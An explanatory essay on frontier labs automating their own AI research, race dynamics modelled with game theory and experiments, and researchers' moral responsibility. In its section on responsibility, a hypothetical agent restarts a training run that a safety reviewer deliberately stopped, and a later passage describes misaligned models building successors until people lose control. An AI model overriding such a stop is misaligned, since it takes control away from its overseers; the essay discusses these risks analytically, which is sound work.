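# Race dynamics and the moral responsibility of AI researchers who automate their own work

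## AI researchers who automate their own work

A few companies, known as frontier laboratories, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic now hand a growing part of their own work to the systems they build. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Taken further, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have such a system.

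A researcher who succeeds in automating AI research may make her own skills unnecessary, along with those of many people who had no say, and may help create something that nobody can control. Many researchers respond that a rival would build the same systems if they stopped. How far this excuses them, and what they owe other people if it does not, depends partly on moral argument and partly on how much of the research AI systems already do, which is hard for outsiders to establish.

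### What the work consists of

Anthropic divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks progress in the field, gives a finer list of more than sixty tasks. Its six groups follow the cycle of a research project: deciding what to work on, designing the experiment, building the code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them to colleagues. Much of this work is closer to maintenance than to discovery, such as monitoring a training run and recovering it when it goes wrong, or keeping a large cluster of chips working.

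OpenAI used the same six groups to sort the output of its coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that code for research and infrastructure was the largest share in January 2026. By August every group had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments; attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them.

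Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison with a person is more informative than the number 52.

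A harder trial gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how to make a weak model reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

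Claude's record is more mixed at choosing the next step. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher had chosen badly and gone off on a detour, and showed various models only the work up to that point. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

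### The laboratories' own figures

The most familiar figure is the share of code written by AI. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. When articles in 2025 reported that AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* expressed doubt that this was true. Even an exact share of lines would be a poor measure of how much of the work is automated, since most of the tasks on Epoch AI's list do not result in code.

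Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tries to measure the work itself, using a scale that Epoch AI devised for its task list.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2, "assists" | Speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large chunks under close human direction |
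| 4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached "collaborates" or higher, and none had reached level 5. Even when Claude leads, a person still sets the task and approves the result. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic concedes the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk. Epoch AI describes its own ratings on the scale as quite subjective.

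In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction. Some of these would take an experienced person several days. Its next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions. OpenAI itself judged that it had met the first goal. As part of its evidence, it reported that in mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. However, an hour of agent running time is not necessarily equivalent to an hour of human work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

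### Whether research is going faster

A laboratory could automate most of its tasks and gain little speed, because the remaining tasks limit the speed of the whole project. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with eight spent on coding and running experiments and two on deciding what to try. Even if an AI system did the coding and experiments instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so it could be at most five times as fast. At Anthropic, Claude already writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

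Measures of activity tend to overstate progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. In March the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the real effect was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had considered an earlier survey of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a substantial speed-up well before full automation.

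Estimates of that speed-up have since risen. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September 2026, put it at 1.5 times or more. On 5 November, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control of the process.

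Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about twelve times as productive on average. Amdahl's law would predict roughly this gap between twelve and 1.9, but inflated self-reports would also produce it.

METR's figure is better evidence than anything the laboratories have published about themselves, but it has limits. Benchmarks measure progress on well-specified tasks, which AI systems handle best. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's own team had some disagreements and that Anthropic's redactions restricted what METR could publish. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go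 faster. According to him, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, was more concerned and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

Outsiders can't easily settle such a disagreement, because METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it and published what Anthropic agreed to release. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, by researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

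### What researchers expect

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) give the fullest account of what researchers themselves think. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. They found seven participants through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and earlier participants' recommendations, so the sample leans towards people who had already thought about the question. Field alone devised the categories for the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts, so the counts below are best taken as rough.

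Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI systems first speed up programming, then take over parts of a project, and finally run whole cycles of research. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The eight researchers interviewed earlier for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) also thought engineering would be easier to automate than idea generation, and they correctly expected coding to be automated first. Another early study, by Jared Leibowich and colleagues, asked five researchers what the bottlenecks would be if AI research became fully automatic.

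Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought it would amplify the other risks by speeding everything up. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

The researchers interviewed disagreed about how near the automation of their work was, largely according to where they worked. Those at the laboratories mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Laboratory staff said they had watched at close range as one sceptical argument after another turned out false. Sceptics pointed out that the laboratories answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. In the year since the interviews, developments in coding and running experiments have supported the laboratories' view.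 The academics' doubts about ideas and judgement have held up better, judging by McCandlish's summary of the METR report and Anthropic's own 20% figure.

Participants also split over "red lines", capability thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers, but almost all favoured transparency. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about release, half expected laboratories to withhold models that can do AI research and use them internally. METR's investigation partly supports this expectation, since Anthropic had not released the models behind its acceleration.

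The fourteen core questions in these interviews covered motives, forecasts, risks and policy, but not whether participants held themselves responsible for what might follow.

### Three senses of "responsible"

"Responsibility" can mean several things, which an example helps to distinguish. Suppose an engineer at a laboratory writes a tool that lets agents restart failed training runs without waiting for a person. Some months later, an agent uses the tool to restart a run that a safety reviewer had stopped on purpose.

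The engineer is responsible in the sense that she caused what happened, or part of it, as a storm can be responsible for a broken roof. This is a matter of fact, and it would be true even if she could not have foreseen the result. It would also be true if a colleague would have written the same tool within the month, since hers was the one that ran.

Whether a researcher is to blame depends on what she knew, what she could have found out and what choices she had. If she warned her manager that the tool could not recognise a deliberate stop, and he told her to ship it anyway, most of the blame is his. If she skipped the check to meet a deadline, a good deal of it is hers, even though the chain of causes is the same in both cases.

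Someone also has to disable the tool and find out what the restarted run did. This duty may fall on the engineer because she knows the code best, even if nobody blames her for anything. If she has left the company, it passes to whoever now looks after the tool, even though that person had no part in causing the problem.

Common excuses address one kind of responsibility but not the others. "I didn't know" is a defense against blame, but it doesn't remove a duty to switch the tool off. "Someone else would have built it" shows at most that the harm would have happened anyway, not that the researcher didn't cause it. Whether it lessens blame or cancels a duty needs a separate argument.

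### Lost jobs and loss of control

If a tool that restarts runs works perfectly and no agent misuses it, but the laboratory dismisses the night staff who used to restart them by hand, those staff have been displaced. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of demand for a person's skills, because a machine does the work. It differs from loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct or stop.

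The fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews. Loss of employment or of human relevance came up in six. One professor expected recursive self-improvement to leave companies needing far fewer researchers, which would make his profession "irrelevant."

Loss of control and job displacement also have different causes. Anthropic describes one way that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their developers intended. If models build their successors, these faults could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control of the systems. Job displacement doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Anthropic would expect major changes even if AI capabilities froze at their present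 level, and it claims that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will ever happen therefore have a reason to worry less about this route to loss of control, but little reason to worry less about jobs.

An argument that answers concerns about job loss may not answer concerns about losing control of AI. It may be true that earlier machines destroyed jobs and new ones appeared in time, but that doesn't address the danger of a system nobody can switch off. Money can make up for some of what a dismissed worker loses, whereas a society that had lost control of its AI systems might have no way to repair the damage. Similarly, a researcher may do good work in AI safety, which aims to keep such systems under human control, without helping anyone whose job the systems take. She may even speed up the displacement. OpenAI expects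 that its automated AI researcher can also serve as an automated safety researcher, and a laboratory has a strong reason to replace staff with a system that people can trust to do research unsupervised.

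## How competition shapes what laboratories and researchers choose

A laboratory that automates its research before its rivals can expect to build better models sooner, and so win customers, investors and staff. Its rivals know this too, so each developer is under pressure to go faster or take more risk because the others may do so. This pressure is called race dynamics. The alternative is pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development, alone or by agreement.

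The managers of two laboratories may both prefer that everyone go more slowly and still end up racing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps explain when this happens.

### Two games between two laboratories

Suppose laboratories A and B must each choose whether to pace or race without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets. Higher numbers are better.

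| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is worth one more point to A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2 when each could have had 3. A promise from B to pace doesn't change this, because A would still get more by racing. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make pacing the better choice for both.

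| Stag hunt | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Similarly, A does best by doing whatever B does. If A thinks the probability that B will pace is p, A's expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from pacing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Pacing is therefore better when p is above 50%. B makes the same calculation about A. If each thinks the other will probably race, both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right to be pessimistic.

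In a prisoner's dilemma, "they would race anyway" may be true, but A would race even if B paced. In a stag hunt, it is A's only reason for racing, and good evidence that B will pace removes that reason.

### Which game AI resembles

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who writes for the research project AI Impacts, doubts that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. She starts with an ordinary arms race, which is one. Building weapons costs one unit, and a side with more weapons takes everything the other side owns, worth ten units. She then supposes that if either side builds, both lose everything they own. In that case, neither side gains by building, even if the other seems ready to build.

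Her third case lies between these. Building by either side brings disaster half the time, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. On average, the two sides get:

| Grace's mixed case | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold off | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Build | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A side that builds alone loses one unit by building, then has an even chance of gaining or losing ten, so it expects to lose one overall. The side that held off loses ten whichever happens. Each side does best by copying the other, as in the stag hunt, but holding off requires more trust here, because a side should do so only if it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to hold off too.

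With Grace's other numbers unchanged, building is always the better choice if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never the better choice if it is above 90%. Between those points, each side does best by copying the other. Grace says that she made the numbers up, and that human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the cost of the research. If the loss from disaster is set at 100 units, the lower cut-off falls from 45% to about 8%.

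Those cut-offs matter because they are close to what researchers believe. In Grace's survey of more than 550 AI researchers, which she describes in an essay for Time, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% is in a prisoner's dilemma if she counts disaster as a loss of ten units, and in a stag hunt if she counts it as a loss of a hundred.

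Grace's friends argue that racing is worth it if there is any hope of surviving and the other side will build anyway and has worse values, because the whole future is at stake. Grace replies with a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival puts no effort into safety, and a side that puts all its effort there has no chance of finishing first. That side should still put everything into safety, because half of its safety work also makes the rival's system safer, which is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. But if the rival ignored that work, there would be much less reason to give up the chance of winning. Grace thinks her models probably aren't very good and claims only that the case for racing is far from obvious, which they do support.

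Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people do from what is in their interest, in response to the common claim that laboratories are plainly racing. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The other cities' hurry is a poor reason to pull one in. Developers use the race to justify imposing heavy burdens on other people and giving up on coordination, and Grace points out that both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race.

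This is right about the Trojan horse, but in a stag hunt a rival's behaviour matters even when the rival is mistaken, because holding off while the rival races is the worst outcome. Grace accepts a similar point in an earlier essay: holding off may make little sense against an opponent who is wrongly racing, unless one is also talking to that opponent.

The game also depends on whose payoffs are counted. Grace writes in the Time essay that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a lot. Suppose society's payoffs are those of the stag hunt above, but the people who run a laboratory get an extra 1.5 points if it races alone and wins. Racing alone is now worth 4.5 to them, more than the 4 they get from pacing together, so they face a prisoner's dilemma even though the rest of society does not.

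### More teams, and degrees of caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition among laboratories. As in reality, there can be more than two of them, and each can be more or less careful.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

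The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to differ widely, so dropping precautions seldom changes which team wins. If it is close to zero, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

The easiest case to solve is the one in which no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one considers lowering its own s by a tiny amount, ε.

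1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. This costs it ε/n.
3. It has no reason to change s when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = µ/(en). If µ is larger than en, it chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

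| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity usually increase the risk, as one would expect. However, when teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. More surprisingly, information can also increase the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

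Almost all the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues favoured transparency, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing how capable each laboratory's systems are can increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues don't examine the effect of letting laboratories check each other's precautions. That could well help, since a laboratory might be more willing to slow down if it could see that others had done so.

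The model also suggests that automated research could make a race more dangerous by lowering µ. Human review of Claude's code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and a laboratory in that position could gain speed by reviewing less. The more speed it can gain this way, the lower µ is.

These results are deduced from assumptions, without data about actual laboratories. In the model, the race ends when one team wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and no regulator or customer intervenes. If these assumptions hold, the formulas show the direction of each factor's effect, but the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts.

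### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how companies could escape such a race. They think many AI companies would like to take less risk than competition pushes them to take, which makes responsible development a collective action problem, one that no company can solve by itself. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the games above.

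| Condition | In the stag hunt between A and B |
|---|---|
| High trust | A larger p |
| Large shared gains from cooperating | A higher payoff when both pace (4) |
| Little exposure if the other side doesn't cooperate | A higher payoff for pacing alone (1) |
| Little advantage from exploiting the other side | A lower payoff for racing alone (3) |
| Large shared losses if nobody cooperates | A lower payoff when both race (2) |

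A small reduction in what a laboratory loses by pacing alone can make it more willing to pace, even if it trusts its rivals no more than before. If pacing alone were worth 1.5 instead of 1, A would need to think B only 33% likely to pace, instead of 50%.

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products, such as customers who avoid dangerous ones, liability for harm, and regulation. Askell and colleagues think these reasons are weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Automated research weakens them further if a laboratory keeps its best research model for internal use, because the model then has no outside customers who might reject it as unsafe. Half of those with a clear view in Field and colleagues' interviews expected laboratories to do this.

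Askell and her co-authors are more doubtful than Armstrong's group about the advantage of coming first. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that this often outweighs the advantages of being early. AI development may also have no finishing line, in which case companies would keep trying to stay ahead of one another indefinitely. They would still have reason to hurry, especially while the gaps between them were small. Askell and her co-authors say they are analysing the more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. For similar reasons they often treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this and warn that treating companies this way can help to make it true.

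### An experiment on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people act in a race, which we can't learn from theory. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other participant.

In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. A game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

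At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. In a group with a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
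| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before they began, and neither came true. They expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but they did not. After the first results departed from their model, the researchers added the 10% group, whose members chose Unsafe more often than the others.

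The findings they emphasise come from exploring the data afterwards. In their simpler regressions, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 or 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had just chosen Safe. That fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, since participants seem to have been responding to the rival's choices. In the preregistered type of analysis, however, the effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

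The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. Among players who had just chosen Safe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the sum of the estimated coefficients implies that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

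Applying the results to laboratories is a larger problem. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. An Unsafe choice could set back only the player who made it, whereas the worry about AI is that developers will impose the risk on everyone else. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both points and caution that their regressions show associations, which may not be causes. The experiment is fair evidence that people in a short game for small sums watch their rivals closely, but it provides little evidence of how a company with thousands of staff and a safety department would behave.

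### Inside the companies

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as cases to examine how competition affects the influence of staff whose job is to slow a laboratory down when necessary. He defines "ethics suppression" as keeping ethical oversight in place while it has little effect on the company's decisions. This can happen without anyone being hostile to ethics. Reviewers may have less time because development is faster, or may be able to advise but not to stop a release. Responsibility may also be so divided among engineering, legal, policy and product teams that nobody can settle a dispute.

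Frimpong points to Google's dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and its restructuring of its Responsible Innovation teams. He also cites the departures of prominent safety researchers from OpenAI and the company's 2023 leadership crisis. He finds that Meta's oversight tended to react to problems after release. He finds less visible conflict at Microsoft, which had formal review processes before the recent boom.

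The mechanism is plausible, but the study is weak evidence that competition caused any of this. Frimpong worked alone and used only public documents. He also chose companies that had both strong competitive pressure and a documented controversy, so his sample can't show how many companies face the same pressure without controversy, or have similar controversies without the pressure. Microsoft could have served as a counterexample, but Frimpong counts it as support because, he argues, even a company with mature oversight remains exposed to pressure. That reasoning makes it hard to see what kind of company would count as evidence against the theory.

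Still, the idea is useful for thinking about responsibility. An engineer may believe that someone else is checking whether her tool is safe to release, even though that person can no longer delay the release.

### What researchers say about their own reasons

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she had interviewed AI laboratory researchers individually and off the record, for about an hour each. She asked them why they do their work and how they thought AI would affect the world. Some were friends or acquaintances and others were strangers.

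Sun asked people what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, and almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years. She says it is also not uncommon for laboratory researchers to put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10%. Sun says she probably wouldn't build a technology if she believed that about it, so she asked the researchers why they did.

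The more common answer was that AI, if it goes well, will cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from work they dislike, and that this is worth a painful transition. This argument doesn't depend on a race, and the people who make it would presumably want to build AI even if they had no competitors. Someone who disagrees with them has to argue about the benefits and about who bears the risk.

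Sun found the other answer more troubling. Many people in the industry think somebody is bound to build these systems. A researcher at Anthropic may worry about the consequences of her work and still reason that if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on without it. That can easily lead her to think she may as well be involved and make the technology safer, and then that she may as well get rich. Both motives can follow from the same belief about rivals, but only the first gives her a reason to leave if she finds she can't make the technology safer.

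People in Silicon Valley talk of a "permanent underclass", meaning those who will have no economic power once AI does most of the work, and of needing a stake in an AI company to stay out of it. Sun says the phrase is in many ways an "edgy joke" and that most people don't literally believe it, but she takes it somewhat seriously because many young workers have told her it influenced where they chose to work. A friend studying for a doctorate at Berkeley told Sun that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to leave early for jobs at AI laboratories.

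If this is common, fear of displacement helps cause displacement. People who expect AI to make their skills worthless join the companies most likely to do so, which speeds up the work and gives others more reason to be afraid. Each of them could be acting sensibly given what the rest are doing. Like the extra 1.5 points described earlier, a share in the company also gives a researcher something to lose from pacing, even when she believes pacing would be better for everyone.

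Sun also met a few influential people who didn't care whether humans stayed in charge, or preferred that they didn't. This view doesn't depend on a race either, and she thinks it is rare inside the laboratories.

Her account is the most direct evidence here about motives, but it is informal. She talked to people she could reach in one city, nobody else can check what they said, and she describes how common a view is with words like "most" and "a lot". People may also give a writer, or themselves, a more flattering reason than the real one. The interviews show that people give these reasons, but not how many researchers hold each one, or whether researchers would stop work if they no longer believed that rivals would carry on.

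### Experiments on "someone else would do it"

Economists have studied a version of that last question in experiments on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not.

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on markets and morals, in which people chose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* gives the results. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% accepted €10 or less for the mouse's death. In a second group, a seller in charge of a mouse could bargain with a buyer for up to €20. The mouse died if they agreed on a price, and 72% of sellers were willing to trade. In a market of seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% of sellers accepted €10 or less.

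Other economists dispute what this shows. Falk and Szech compared a single decision made alone with repeated decisions in a market. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reports that the difference in results disappeared when Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) had people repeat both kinds of decision. Participants in the mouse experiment also had little basis for the replacement excuse. Each could trade only once, so in any pair of traders at least one could reduce the total number of trades by refusing.

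Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse directly in an experiment. They cite Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) and Bartling and Özdemir (2023) for the example of Tony Blair and Boris Johnson, who both used it to defend British arms sales. In the experiment's markets, each trade made money for the traders and cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. They varied how much each person could trade, and therefore whether one person's refusal could prevent any harm.

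| Market | Can one person's refusal reduce the harm? | Tried to make trades with tiny gains and relatively large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Each person can trade one unit | Yes | 16% |
| Each person can trade three units, in a larger market | Yes | 32% |
| Each person can supply the whole market | No | 83% |

Once the limits were gone, 83% of participants traded, so a few callous people can't explain the result. Trading was just as heavy when the economists ran the unrestricted market with groups of people who all had roughly average moral preferences and knew this about each other. In another version, they showed some participants selected information from earlier sessions, which led them to think that more of the others were trading, and those participants traded more themselves. This is better evidence than the rest, because the experimenters changed what people believed about being replaced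 and saw their behaviour change.

Participants judged trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets. Believing they were replaceable made them more willing to trade without making them think it was much more acceptable. The same may be true of Sun's interviewees, though she didn't test for it.

There are reasons to be careful in applying this to AI researchers. Cancelling a donation does definite harm for a trivial gain, while a researcher may sincerely expect her work to do more good than harm. She also has a salary, colleagues and perhaps a large shareholding at stake, which could make the excuse more tempting than it was in the laboratory. But the excuse may be less true in her case. Any trader could do what another did, but Sun reports that AI companies have offered pay packages of $100 million to poach researchers from one another, which suggests that they don't regard the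 best ones as interchangeable.

The experiment also leaves open whether the excuse is a good one. In the unrestricted market it was usually true, since someone else almost certainly would have traded. It was true because so many people were willing to act on it, but a few would have been enough. There was no limit on how much each person could trade, so one willing buyer and one willing seller could have cancelled all the donations even if everyone else had refused.

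## The view that the technology will come whatever anyone does

When a researcher says that a rival would do her work, her claim is about a few companies as they are now. Some people in the industry go further and think it hardly matters which companies exist or what they want, because somebody will build the technology sooner or later. This is technological determinism, the view that human choices can barely alter the course of technology.

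The idea predates the current AI boom. The mathematician Norbert Wiener said something like it about automatic machines in the 1940s, and the writer Kevin Kelly (2010) suggested that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make a bold version of the claim about AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, they compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley and reaches the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way.

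### The argument from Mechanize

The argument starts from physical constraints. Most inventions need earlier ones, as the telescope needed ground lenses, and nobody chose these dependencies. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next tends to follow quickly, often from several people at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Barnett and his co-authors see the same pattern in AI. From Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

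Societies that had no contact with each other also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Economic incentives explain why societies don't turn down the technologies they discover. A country can easily restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. On this view, nobody can hold back a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, because whoever refuses it falls behind.

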